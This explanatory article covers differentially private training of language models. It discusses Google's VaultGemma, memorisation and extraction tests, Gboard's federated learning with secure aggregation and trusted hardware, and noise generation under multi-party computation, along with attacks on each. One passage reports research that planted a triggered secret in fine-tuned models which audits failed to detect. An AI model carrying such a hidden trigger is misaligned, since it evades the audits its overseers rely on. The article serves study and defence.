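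With a batch of 500 sequences and the same multiplier, the noise would be about 39 times as long as the clipping length, and training would not work. Larger batches include each sequence more often, which weakens the privacy guarantee. But with 13 billion sequences to choose from, the noise needed to offset this grows much more slowly than the batch.

Large batches need a lot of computing. Google used 2,048 of its own AI chips, and in every step each chip processed 64 groups of four sequences. Over the whole run, the chips processed about 53 trillion tokens. A common rule for ordinary training, which Hayes and colleagues followed, is 20 tokens per weight, or 20 billion tokens for a model of this size, although companies often train small models on many more.

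Google ran many smaller experiments to find out how best to use this computing power. The main finding, according to the model's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), is that a developer using DP should train a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual. Google also found that accepting a higher epsilon brings little improvement unless the developer also adds data or computing power. To make the large batches feasible, Google shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens, which is also the most text that VaultGemma can take into account at once.

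### What the noise costs

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size that it had trained without DP, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights and dates from 2019. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five of the tests.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
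| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna describe VaultGemma as about as useful as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier. Some of its scores are worse than they look. For example, about 62% of the BoolQ answers are "yes", so a program that always answered yes would score as well as VaultGemma.

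The gap is widest in general knowledge, which fits the way DP works, since a fact that appears in only one or two sequences has almost no influence on the weights. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles from a title. They then split the results into single claims and used another model to check them against the real articles. For science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained on the same mixture of text without DP. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, even though the real articles did not yet exist when OpenAI trained it.

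VaultGemma made false statements about what it had not learned instead of leaving it out. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise added for differential privacy spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They saw this in models they fine-tuned themselves, where the spread grew as epsilon fell.

They also trained small models on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without noise, a model that already knew English learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an epsilon of 13 or less, it did not learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass. These numbers do not apply to VaultGemma, whose training was far larger. VaultGemma did learn some facts at epsilon 2, because the noise had less effect on its huge batches.

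Developers can use less compute by starting from an ordinary model and applying DP only when they fine-tune it on a smaller, more sensitive set of texts. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on new articles about AI, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct without DP, 33.8% at epsilon 16 and 31.6% at epsilon 8. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 32.9%, so at epsilon 8 it had learned little or nothing about these topics. DP fine-tuning also doesn't protect the original training text, so if the ordinary model has already memorised someone's phone number, the number stays in it.

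Google described VaultGemma at its release as, to its knowledge, the largest and best open model trained from scratch with DP. The model still seems to hold that position. Ramesh and colleagues used it as their example of DP training from scratch in September 2026. By June 2026, one of its developers had moved on to fine-tuning models on companies' private data, the subject of Sinha's 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

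### One sequence, or seven copies of it

VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. A short blog post may therefore share a sequence with other people's texts, and the guarantee then covers them all together. A ten-page court judgment spans several sequences, so if it names the same witness on every page, the guarantee for one sequence does not cover everything the judgment reveals about that witness.

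Repeated documents cause a similar problem, because each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee, as if it came from someone else. Google used some sources more heavily than others in the training text, so a single document could appear up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three.

If a text appears seven times in the dataset, its protection depends on how much the probability of any output can change when all seven copies are removed. Removing one copy changes that probability by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, ignoring delta. Each further removal can change it by the same factor again, so removing all seven changes it by a factor of at most e^14, about 1.2 million. The guarantee for the text as a whole therefore has an epsilon of 14.

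Under pure DP, an attacker's chance of extracting a secret is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves a more general form of this result. The last column of the table below shows how many random digits a secret number needs for this limit to stay below 1% when the attacker has a single guess.

| Copies | Epsilon | Highest belief from a prior of 50% | Highest belief from a prior of one in a million | Digits a secret needs |
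|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.0007% | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 0.005% | 4 |
| 7 | 14 | 99.9999% | 55% | 9 |

With seven copies, an attacker who began with a one-in-a-million suspicion could come to think it more likely than not without violating the guarantee. The guarantee would place no limit on the extraction of a six-digit code. Delta also grows but remains small, at about two in 100,000.

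Che and colleagues show that multiplying epsilon by the number of copies slightly overstates how often the best attacker can be right about whether a text was in the data. The exact limit for seven copies is still 99.97%. Real attacks on VaultGemma are probably right much less often, because the calculation ignores that the copies usually fall into different batches. But an epsilon of 2 for one sequence doesn't guarantee this to someone whose text Google used seven times.

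The limit of seven also applies only to copies that Google made itself. If a hundred websites carry the same press release, the training text may contain a hundred versions of it before any resampling, and the formal epsilon reaches 200. The same applies to a fact that many pages state in different words. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on it, but if many sequences contain it, VaultGemma will generally be able to provide it. They add that a guarantee covering all of one user's data would be better where the developer knows which data belong to whom, as Google does when it trains on text from phone keyboards.

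### Google's test and a harder one

Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation using about a million samples from across its training text. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sample and compared the output with the next 50. No output matched the original exactly or differed from it by 10% or less. The same kind of test had detected some memorisation in every earlier Gemma model.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, suspected that most of those samples were texts hardly any model would memorise. They selected harder cases from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Each passage appeared at least five times in the Pile, and its first 50 tokens always had the same continuation. They left out passages that merely repeated themselves and kept only those that a model could produce in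 response to some prompt, which left 14,460 passages.

| | VaultGemma 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reproduction | 7.6% | 10.7% | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| Reproduction with less than 10% difference | 12.7% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma thus completed about 1,100 of the passages exactly. One was a SHA-1 hash, a string of random-looking characters. Given the first half, the model produced the second, which nobody could work out from general knowledge of English. When the researchers gave each model five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%.

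Both results can be true because the two tests used very different samples. If even 100 of Google's million samples had been like the passages from the Pile, one would expect VaultGemma to have reproduced seven or eight of them, so such passages must have been very rare among Google's samples. Google's result is good evidence about typical training text, but little evidence about the small part that is repeated many times. The second result also does not violate the privacy guarantee, which becomes weaker with each copy of a passage.

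The 7.6% figure is uncertain. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not check whether, or how often, it contained these passages. Some may appear hundreds of times on the web, as software licences do. A model can also complete a standard phrase correctly without having memorised any particular copy of it.

The comparison suggests that DP helped somewhat with frequently repeated text, but it can't show how much of the improvement over the other models came from DP. Gemma 2 2B is about twice the size of VaultGemma, and larger models generally memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma, but its developer trained it on different data.

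Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 simple prompts that asked for the phone number, email address or billing address of someone with a common first name. By searching the web, they confirmed that two of the answers contained details of real people, one of them an employee of a London council. The researchers do not treat this as evidence of memorisation, because they could not check the training data for the details. If the details appear on many public pages, DP would not have hidden them.

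Both memorisation tests prompted the model with the original opening of a passage, but a model can also reproduce memorised text in response to a very different prompt. Che and colleagues fine-tuned language models to recite a planted secret after a special trigger, and the usual audits did not detect this. The DP guarantee covers every prompt, including those no tester thinks of trying, which is its main advantage for text that appears only once.

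### Who is protected from whom

| Whose text | From people who use or download the model | From Google |
|---|---|---|
| Text that appears in one sequence | Protected, at epsilon 2 | Not protected |
| A one-sequence text that Google used seven times | Hardly any guarantee, at epsilon 14 | Not protected |
| Text or personal details found on many pages | No useful guarantee | Not protected |

VaultGemma best protects people who wrote, or are the subject of, something that appears only once in the training text. If someone mentioned an illness in a single forum post, differential privacy guarantees a limit on what the model reveals about it, even if all the model's users work together. A well-known author gets much less protection, because many people have copied and quoted the author's work.

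VaultGemma's differential privacy does not protect anyone from Google, which acted as the trusted curator. Outsiders also have to trust Google's account of the training, since they cannot work out epsilon from the finished weights.

VaultGemma requires little of this trust, because its training text came from web documents, code and scientific articles, which Google could have read anyway. People would have more reason to object if a company collected their private messages and then promised to add noise.

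## Learning from phone keyboards at Google

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones, suggests the next word as people type. To make good suggestions, its model has to learn from real messages, which are far more private than the web pages VaultGemma was trained on. Google's server sees whatever the phones send during training, and everyone who has the keyboard receives the finished model and can examine it. Secure aggregation, a form of MPC, protects people's typing from the server, while DP protects it from those who receive the model. Google has trained Gboard's models with neither method, with one, with both, and most recently with DP on special hardware.

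### One round of federated learning

Google introduced federated learning in 2017, as McMahan and Thakurta recall in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022). The typed text stays on the phone, and training proceeds in rounds, which Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) describe in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*:

1. The server selects some of the phones that are available at that moment, which usually means that they are charging and on Wi-Fi.
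2. Each phone downloads the current model and trains it briefly on its own text.
3. Each phone subtracts the old weights from the new ones and sends the difference, called an update.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model and starts the next round.

In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), most training rounds used at least 6,500 phones, and a next-word model took 530 to 3,600 rounds to train. These models have only a few million weights, so a phone can train one overnight.

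An update can reveal what someone typed even though it contains no text. Gboard's next-word models store a row of 96 numbers for each of the 10,000 to 20,000 words in their vocabulary. Training changes a word's row only if the word comes before another word in the phone's text. After training on "the clinic called again", a phone sends an update in which the rows for "the", "clinic" and "called" are nonzero and nearly all the others are zero. Anyone who reads the update can list those words, and gradient inversion may recover some of their order from the other weights. An unusual surname would be safer, since words outside the vocabulary share a single row.

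At first, users' only protection from the server was Google's promise to add up their updates and discard them. Zhang and colleagues write that the service keeps no log of individual updates, and that access controls, code reviews and a rule that several people must authorise sensitive actions enforce this. Users had to trust Google to follow those rules, and to trust that the model had not memorised their messages, because nothing limited what it could reveal to the people who received it.

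### Masks that cancel

With secure aggregation, the server can add up the updates without seeing any of them. In Boston, the university and the council each held one piece of every wage figure. Google has only one server, so the phones hold the masks themselves. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret mask, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. In this invented example, phones A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 100:

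| | Update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | 4 | +31 | +58 | | 93 |
| Phone B | 7 | −31 | | +90 | 66 |
| Phone C | 2 | | −58 | −90 | 54 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The server adds 93, 66 and 54 to get 213, which is 13 modulo 100. The phones don't have to send each other the masks. Capano and colleagues explain that two phones can exchange public keys and use them to compute the same secret. A real update has millions of entries, so each pair uses its secret to generate a mask for every entry.

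Phones often lose their connection or leave the charger. Suppose C drops out after agreeing on its masks but before sending anything. The server has 93 and 66, which add up to 59 modulo 100 instead of 11, because the masks of 58 and 90 no longer cancel. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz et al., 2017) allows for this by having each phone first split the secret behind its masks into shares and distribute them among the other phones. If C disappears, the server collects shares from enough of the remaining phones to reconstruct C's masks, then subtracts them to get 11.

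This repair could let a dishonest server learn C's update. The server could receive C's 54, pretend that C had dropped out, and ask the others for C's masks. It could then compute 54 + 58 + 90 = 202, which gives C's update, 2, modulo 100. To prevent this, each phone adds a second mask of its own and distributes shares of that too. For any one phone, the others will help the server remove either the shared masks or the phone's own mask, but never both.

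### What the server can learn from the sums

Secure aggregation gives the server a sum with no added noise. If only one of 6,500 phones typed "chemotherapy" that day, the row for that word in the sum contains only that phone's contribution. The sum then reveals to the server that someone typed the word, but not which phone it came from.

Even after thousands of updates are added together, the server can test a guess about one phone's text. Suppose it suspects that the text included certain sentences. It calculates the update they would produce, multiplies this by the sum of all the updates, entry by entry, and adds up the products. If the guess is right, the phone's own update contributes its squared length. The other 6,499 updates contribute positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel. If all updates have the same length and point in unrelated directions, then for a model with 2.4 million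 weights their remaining total is typically about 5% of the phone's contribution, so the server can easily tell whether it guessed correctly.

In *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2024), Ngo, Östman and colleagues tested whether a server could tell which of two possible updates a phone sent. They concluded that secure aggregation gives weak protection even in a single round, because other phones' updates are a poor substitute for noise when a model has many weights. The test would work less well in practice, because real updates have a lot in common and a server can rarely guess one exactly.

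Repeated sums cause the same problem as the clinics' totals of 60 and 61. If the server gets a sum of 13 from all three phones and later 11 from A and B alone, and A and B sent the same updates both times, it can subtract to find that C's update was 2. In Gboard this subtraction would be inexact, because a phone has to wait between one and six days before it can take part again, and by then the model has changed.

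A dishonest server could do better by filling a round with fake phones whose updates it already knows, then subtracting those updates from the sum. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, and *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the weaknesses of aggregation based on MPC. Gboard's phones send a token to show that they are genuine, but Google runs the service that checks the tokens, so this protects against outsiders and not against Google.

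The server can also isolate a phone without using fake phones, by sending different phones different models. Pasquini and colleagues (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that this can recover one phone's update exactly, however many phones take part. In a network with ReLU units, for example, the server can choose weights that make every unit output zero for any input, which makes most of the gradient zero too. If A and B receive such a model and C receives a normal one, A and B send zeros under their masks. The aggregation protocol still runs correctly, so the masks cancel and the server's sum is C's update.

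The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends checking that all phones have the same model. One way is to make each mask depend on a hash of the model as well as on the pair's secret, so that the masks cancel only if both phones received the same weights. This would not detect a harmful model that the server sent to everyone. Having the phones add noise before masking is a more general defence because it limits what any sum can reveal. The next section explains how participants can share the work of adding noise.

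### Noise from a server that users have to trust

Google addressed the risk from the finished model first. In 2020 it began clipping updates and adding noise when training its Spanish model in Spain, but it had no formal privacy guarantee. The privacy accounting for DP-SGD, the method behind VaultGemma, assumes that the trainer picks each batch at random, which Google cannot do with phones because it has to use whichever ones are charging.

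In February 2022 Google replaced the Spanish model with one trained by an algorithm called DP-FTRL, which does not need random selection of phones. In each round, the server adds noise that partly cancels the noise of earlier rounds. The error in the model therefore grows much more slowly than it would with independent noise, which would make it about 32 times that of a single round after 1,000 rounds. The privacy guarantee depends on the amount of noise, how many rounds one phone can join, and how far apart those rounds are.

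*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) gives the Spanish model's guarantee as an epsilon of 8.9 at a delta of one in ten billion. Xu and Zhang describe it as the first formal guarantee announced for a production neural network trained directly on user data. Google often states such guarantees instead as a single number, rho (ρ), which comes from a variant of DP that suits Gaussian noise. Here rho is half the square of the largest change one phone can make to the result, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A smaller rho means a stronger guarantee, and the rhos of separate releases add up. The Spanish model had a rho of 0.81.

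By May 2023 all of Gboard's neural next-word models had a DP guarantee, and by February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 language models with epsilons between 0.994 and 13.69. The range is wide mainly because some languages have many more users than others:

| Next-word model | Phones available (estimate) | Most rounds one phone joined | Rho | Epsilon | Best attacker is right at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
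| Portuguese in Portugal, 2023 | 0.83 million | 8 of 530 | 1.86 | 13.69 | 83% |
| US English, early 2023 | 13 million | 7 of 2,800 | 1.31 | 11.2 | 79% |
| US English, June 2023 | 15 million | 2 of 1,360 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 64% |
| Portuguese in Brazil, 2024 | 16.6 million | 2 of 2,000 | 0.014 | 0.994 | 53% |

Where Google published only rho or only epsilon, the other value is calculated from the formula for Gaussian noise, with delta set to one in ten billion. The last column is based on an attacker who starts with even odds of guessing correctly, knows the data on every other phone and sees every version of the model. For Gaussian noise, this attacker is right with probability Φ(√(ρ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

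With 830,000 phones in Portugal and 6,500 needed per round, the server would run out of new phones after about 127 rounds, so it has to use some of them repeatedly. In Brazil, it could take more than 12,000 phones per round and still use each one at most twice. For the same feature, users in Portugal therefore got a much weaker privacy guarantee than users in Brazil.

Xu and Zhang call an epsilon of 10 reasonable for machine learning and an epsilon of 1 strong. At 10, the formal limit would allow an attacker's belief to rise from 50% to 99.995%. As with VaultGemma, epsilon has to cover rare unlucky draws of the noise, so the last column is a better guide to what usually happens.

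### Everything one phone contributed

These guarantees have a much larger privacy unit than VaultGemma's sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google calls them user-level DP because the bound covers everything a person's phone contributes to training. If someone mentions an illness in fifty messages, the guarantee covers all fifty together.

Strictly speaking, the unit of privacy is a device. A person who types on a phone and a tablet can change the model twice as much, which multiplies rho by four. For the US English model of June 2023, that would raise epsilon from 4.5 to about 9.6.

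Each guarantee also covers only one model. In 2023, Gboard's next-word model for British English had a rho of 0.48, and a second model, which re-ranks candidate words during typing, had a rho of 0.89. A phone that helped to train both has a combined rho of 1.37, or an epsilon of about 11.5, and each later model trained on its data adds more. Xu and colleagues also leave out the privacy loss from a "modest amount" of tuning before the final run.

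In this arrangement, the server can read each phone's update and adds the noise itself. It is the trusted curator described in the first section, except that it receives updates instead of text. Someone who downloads the keyboard can learn little about any one phone from the model, but users have to trust Google not to read the updates and to add the noise it says it adds.

### Both methods together

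By June 2023 Google was using secure aggregation for a small Gboard model that decides when to correct a keystroke. That month it launched its first language model to combine secure aggregation with DP, for next-word prediction in US English. Its rho was 0.25, compared with 1.31 for the model it replaced, and users accepted its suggestions about as often. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rho, which secure aggregation did not cause, to changes such as better preliminary training on public text and stricter limits on how often a phone could take part.

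Secure aggregation changed whom users had to trust. If the server followed the protocol, it could no longer read individual updates. But it still saw each exact sum, because it was the server that added the noise. Xu and colleagues assume that the server is semi-honest. Users had to trust Google not to send some phones a different model, invent fake phones or leave out the noise. Outsiders could not have detected missing noise.

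Only two of the more than twenty models that Xu and colleagues describe used both secure aggregation and DP. Training with secure aggregation was noticeably slower, and the protocol had difficulty handling the large groups of phones that make DP work well. In July 2025, Xu and Zhang reported in *Synthetic and federated* that every production Gboard language model trained on user data had a DP guarantee. They described the system as having a trusted server.

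### A computer that proves which program it runs

Google has since moved the training into trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is a part of a processor that keeps a program and its data isolated from everything else on the machine, including the administrator, and can prove to outsiders which program it runs. In this proof, called attestation, the processor computes a hash of the firmware, operating system and program, and signs it with a key unique to the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip's manufacturer can check the signature. If the program's source code is public, they can also compile it and see whether they get the same hash.

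Gboard first used this hardware to find words missing from its dictionary. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) mentions this use, and *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) gives the results. Previously, phones added noise to users' words before sending them, which protected users from the server only at an epsilon of 10 per day. With the noise added inside a TEE, epsilon fell to 1.1 per week, and Google found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

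Training a model this way came later. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a system in which phones no longer calculate updates. They encrypt their training text and upload it, in these steps:

1. A key service, which runs in TEEs of its own, creates a public key for encryption and a private key for decryption, and proves which program it is running.
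2. The phone checks the proof. It also checks that a public log lists the key service's program and an access policy, which contains the complete training program.
3. The phone encrypts its text with the public key, ties it to that policy and uploads it.
4. The training machine proves to the key service that it is running the program in the policy. Only then does the key service release the private key.
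5. The program trains the model inside TEEs and releases only versions with DP noise.

The key service also has to prevent Google from running the same round twice, because two noisy versions of one result reveal more than a single version does. Daly and colleagues describe a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It may restart from its saved state after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier. An earlier restart would release the model of round 200 again with fresh noise.

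Collecting the text in advance also improves the guarantee. The old system had to use whichever phones were available, so some took part often and many never did. When Google trained a Japanese model over 38 days, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones it observed contributed. With the new system, it collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, spreading the data evenly reduced the maximum number of rounds that used any one phone's data from eight to three.

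Google then compared a new English model with the one in production, in a test with 3.5 million phones in each group. People typed equally fast and corrected the suggestions equally often with either model. The new model had a rho of 0.215 and the old one 0.641, which correspond to epsilons of about 4.1 and 7.5. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

Users no longer have to take Google's word that it adds the noise, because anyone can check this in the published program, and the phone releases its data only to that program. They have to trust that AMD's and Intel's chips work as described, and that someone competent has read the program. They still have to trust the keyboard app, which Google writes and which handles everything they type. Google's operators can see which encrypted uploads each round uses, but not what is in them.

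### How the hardware can fail

A TEE hides the contents of memory and messages, but not everything about them. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) looked for ways an insider at Google could get around DP on the company's platform. They studied programs that count users by category, such as how many people use each app on each type of phone.

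In one attack, the insider submits fake entries for five apps, all on Android, and arranges for a single real user's entry to join them. One machine then sends the encrypted table of counts to another, which adds the noise. In an early version of the software, this message was 190 bytes long if the real entry was another "Reddit, Android" and 217 bytes if it was "Reddit, iOS", because a new category needs a new line in the table. The insider can read the length from the network traffic without decrypting anything. DP doesn't prevent this leak because it protects the final counts, not the length of a message sent before the noise is added.

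Another attack uses the machine's memory. A table of counts takes up more memory once it reaches a certain size, so an insider can fill it with fake categories to just below that size and watch whether one more entry makes it grow. Such indirect clues are called side channels. Bell-Clark and colleagues add a random amount of padding to each message to hide its length, and propose making the table grow at random moments to block the memory attack. Both defences are differentially private. They leave other side channels to future research, including the timing of messages and the pattern in which a program reads and writes its memory.

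Attackers who control the host machine's operating system can observe more. SNPeek, a tool published in 2026 for AMD's chips, lets them track which areas of memory a program uses and see when the encrypted contents of a location change. Gascón and Raykova cite SNPeek and a similar attack, TDXray, in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), and expect researchers to find more such attacks.

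Physical access to a server makes some attacks worse. In the 2025 TEE.fail attack, researchers attached inexpensive equipment to servers' memory modules and recovered keys that some chips use to sign their proofs. With such a key, an operator could make a server appear to run the published program while it runs a different one. The chips' makers generally do not promise protection against someone who can open the machine. This exception matters for Gboard because the TEEs are supposed to protect users from Google, which owns the building where the servers are kept.

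A breach would also expose more than before, because the new system holds the text itself, under encryption. In the old system, a server that cheated could obtain updates, from which it might reconstruct some of the text. Daly and colleagues limit the damage by having the key service stop decrypting uploads after a set period, such as 30 days, although they describe this limit as "best-effort".

Gascón and Raykova reduce the dependence on hardware by running secure aggregation inside a TEE. Each phone sends one encrypted message and can then go offline, which removes the main difficulty of the older protocol. Small groups of other phones help the server decrypt only the total, with DP noise already included. Even if an attacker breaks into the TEE, they find no individual phone's data in its memory. Google is introducing the method for statistics about Android's safety features. It works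 for sums, but Gboard's new training program has to read the decrypted text, so a successful attack on the hardware could still expose people's messages.

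## Adding the noise inside the encrypted computation

Gboard's users have to trust either Google's server or the makers of the chips inside it. Several hospitals that want to publish a joint model may have nobody they would all trust with their records. They can replace the trusted curator with an MPC protocol, in which the computing servers add the DP noise before anyone sees a result. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed this in *Our Data, Ourselves* (2006), the year DP itself appeared.

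Their protocol counts the participants who have some trait. It follows the two-step recipe from the first section, which is to choose a differentially private computation and then run it under MPC:

1. Each participant splits its answer, 0 or 1, into shares for all the others, using a form of secret sharing that lets the recipients check that their shares are consistent.
2. The participants check together that every hidden value x is 0 or 1, by testing whether x² = x.
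3. They generate shares of a random noise value that none of them knows.
4. Each participant adds up all the shares it holds, including its share of the noise.
5. They combine these totals, which reveals only the count plus the noise.

The protocol works if fewer than a third of the participants misbehave. A dishonest participant can still answer 1 instead of 0, but the check in step 2 stops it from entering 5,000. A small group of facilitators can also run the protocol for everyone, as computing servers do in most later systems.

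The hospitals could in principle train a model this way, because each step of DP-SGD, the method used to train VaultGemma, sums clipped gradients and adds noise.

### One draw of noise instead of a million

Suppose a million people want to count how many of them have a certain disease, with epsilon set to 1. With local DP, each person adds Laplace noise to their own answer. As in the drug survey in the first section, the error grows with the square root of the number of people, and here it is about 1,400. A curator, or an MPC protocol replacing the curator, adds a single draw of Laplace noise to the finished count, so the error is about 1.4. If 1,000 of the million people have the disease, the local method can hardly detect them, while the MPC count is usually off by one or two.

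Better local noise would not eliminate the gap in error. Beimel and colleagues proved that when n people each send one noisy answer, the error stays at around the square root of n, and that a few rounds of follow-up questions reduce it only slightly.

With MPC, the DP guarantee usually holds only against attackers who lack the computing power to break the encryption, a limit that does not apply when a curator adds the noise. Beimel and colleagues describe a protocol in which each person adds a little noise to their answer and encrypts it. One participant combines the encrypted answers into an encryption of their sum, and all of them have to cooperate to decrypt it. The noise in each message is far too weak to protect anyone, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and read every answer almost exactly. Capano and colleagues account for this by adding the chance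 of breaking the encryption to delta. With typical keys that chance is about 1 in 2^128, which makes no practical difference, but it rules out pure DP, which requires a delta of zero.

Some protocols based on secret sharing avoid this condition, because the shares reveal nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, but they need many more messages. Beimel and colleagues showed that any such protocol needs more than about nt/4 messages to withstand t colluders if it counts over n people in few rounds with an error well below the square root of n. For a million people, half of whom may collude, that is about 125 billion messages, compared with a few million for the version with encryption.

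### Who makes the noise

Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it and recover the exact answer. The participants can have one server generate the noise, each generate part of it, or generate it jointly under MPC.

A single server can draw the noise and pass it to the others in encrypted form or as shares. Capano and colleagues call such a server semi-trusted, because it may learn either the noise or the noisy result, but not both. This takes almost no extra time and adds no more noise than a curator would. But if the hospitals publish their model, the server will know both, and the guarantee no longer holds against it. To prevent this, the server can encrypt a long list of candidate noise values, which the other servers shuffle before picking one. Nobody then knows which value was used, though a longer list takes more work.

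Splitting the noise among participants suits secure aggregation, in which masks already hide each participant's contribution from the server. Each participant adds a small amount of Gaussian noise before masking. The variances add up, so the total noise can be enough for differential privacy even though no single participant's noise is.

Let V be the variance that the DP guarantee requires, and suppose each of n participants adds noise with variance v. If t of them collude, they can subtract their own noise from the published sum, which leaves a variance of (n − t)·v. This must still be at least V, so each participant needs

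v = V / (n − t).

When nobody subtracts anything, the published sum contains noise with variance n·V/(n − t). For 100 participants:

| Colluders to withstand | Variance each participant adds | Total variance | Typical error compared with a curator's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | V/100 | V | the same |
| 50 | V/50 | 2V | 1.4 times |
| 90 | V/10 | 10V | 3.2 times |
| 99 | V | 100V | 10 times |

Dwork and colleagues mention a simple scheme of this kind in which each participant adds noise with variance 1.5·V/n, which is the same formula with a third of the participants colluding. If some participants may also drop out, the group must subtract their number from n as well. The group must choose t before it starts, and a cautious choice makes the result less accurate for everyone, even if all participants turn out to be honest.

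Full protection requires much less extra noise when only a few parties generate the noise. The total variance only doubles with two servers, one of which may be dishonest, and triples with three hospitals that each distrust both of the others.

Partial noise also depends on participants not adding too much. A participant that adds no noise does no more harm than a colluder, which the formula allows for, but one that adds an enormous amount can ruin the result. Participants could prove in zero knowledge that they drew their noise correctly, but Capano and colleagues cite work in which such a proof could take hours for a single value.

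### Tossing coins that nobody sees

If the participants generate the noise jointly under MPC, no one knows it, so no one can subtract it, and a single draw of variance V is enough. Dwork and colleagues build this noise from coin tosses. Each participant secret-shares a bit that should be random, although a dishonest participant could always choose 1. Once all the bits are fixed, the group draws a public random bit for each hidden bit and flips the hidden bit if the public one is 1. This makes every hidden bit random, even if its owner did not choose it randomly.

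Each coin then counts as plus or minus a half, and the sum of many coins closely resembles Gaussian noise. By their formula, a count at epsilon 1 and delta one in a million needs about 930 coins, which gives the noise a standard deviation of about 15. Dishonest participants still know the coins they contributed, so the group needs extra coins to make up for those.

Later systems mostly imitate the way an ordinary computer draws Gaussian noise. The servers first create two random numbers u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1, for example by combining random bits from each server, so that one honest server is enough to make the outcome random. They then calculate

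√(−2 ln u₁) · cos(2πu₂)

and multiply the result by the standard deviation they need. On shares, the logarithm, root and cosine all require long approximations. Capano and colleagues found that adding joint Gaussian noise took 2.9 seconds per training batch, compared with about 5 milliseconds when each party drew its noise alone. They describe joint sampling as roughly 1,000 times slower, though these two figures give a ratio of about 560.

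Whole-number noise would suit MPC better because shares are whole numbers, but the usual ways of drawing it repeat a step until a condition is met. The number of repetitions would reveal information about the noise, so the servers must always run as many as could plausibly be needed. With three servers, two of them in Germany and California, one draw from a whole-number version of the Gaussian distribution took nearly four minutes, compared with 19 seconds for the ordinary version. A draw from the Skellam distribution, which also produces whole numbers, took about 20 minutes even on a local network.

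### Noise with gaps in it

Multiplying the noise by the standard deviation at the end can destroy the privacy guarantee, because the servers use numbers with limited precision. In *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, Fu and Wang (2026) discovered this problem.

Suppose the three clinics want to publish their count with Laplace noise of scale 3, which corresponds to an epsilon of one third, and the servers keep two decimal places. The servers draw noise of scale 1, say 0.80, multiply it by 3 to get 2.40, add that to the count of 60, and publish 62.40. The noise they draw can be any multiple of 0.01, but multiplying it by 3 leaves only multiples of 0.03.

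An attacker who wants to know whether the true count is 60 or 61 can now check what noise each would require. If the count is 60, the noise was 2.40, which is 80 times 0.03. If it is 61, the noise was 1.40, which is not a multiple of 0.03, so the servers could not have produced it and the count must be 60. At this epsilon, an attacker who starts at even odds should never become more than 58% sure.

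More noise makes the attack easier, because the gaps get wider. The attack fails if the two candidate answers differ by an exact multiple of the gap, but for a model with thousands of weights this would have to be true of every weight.

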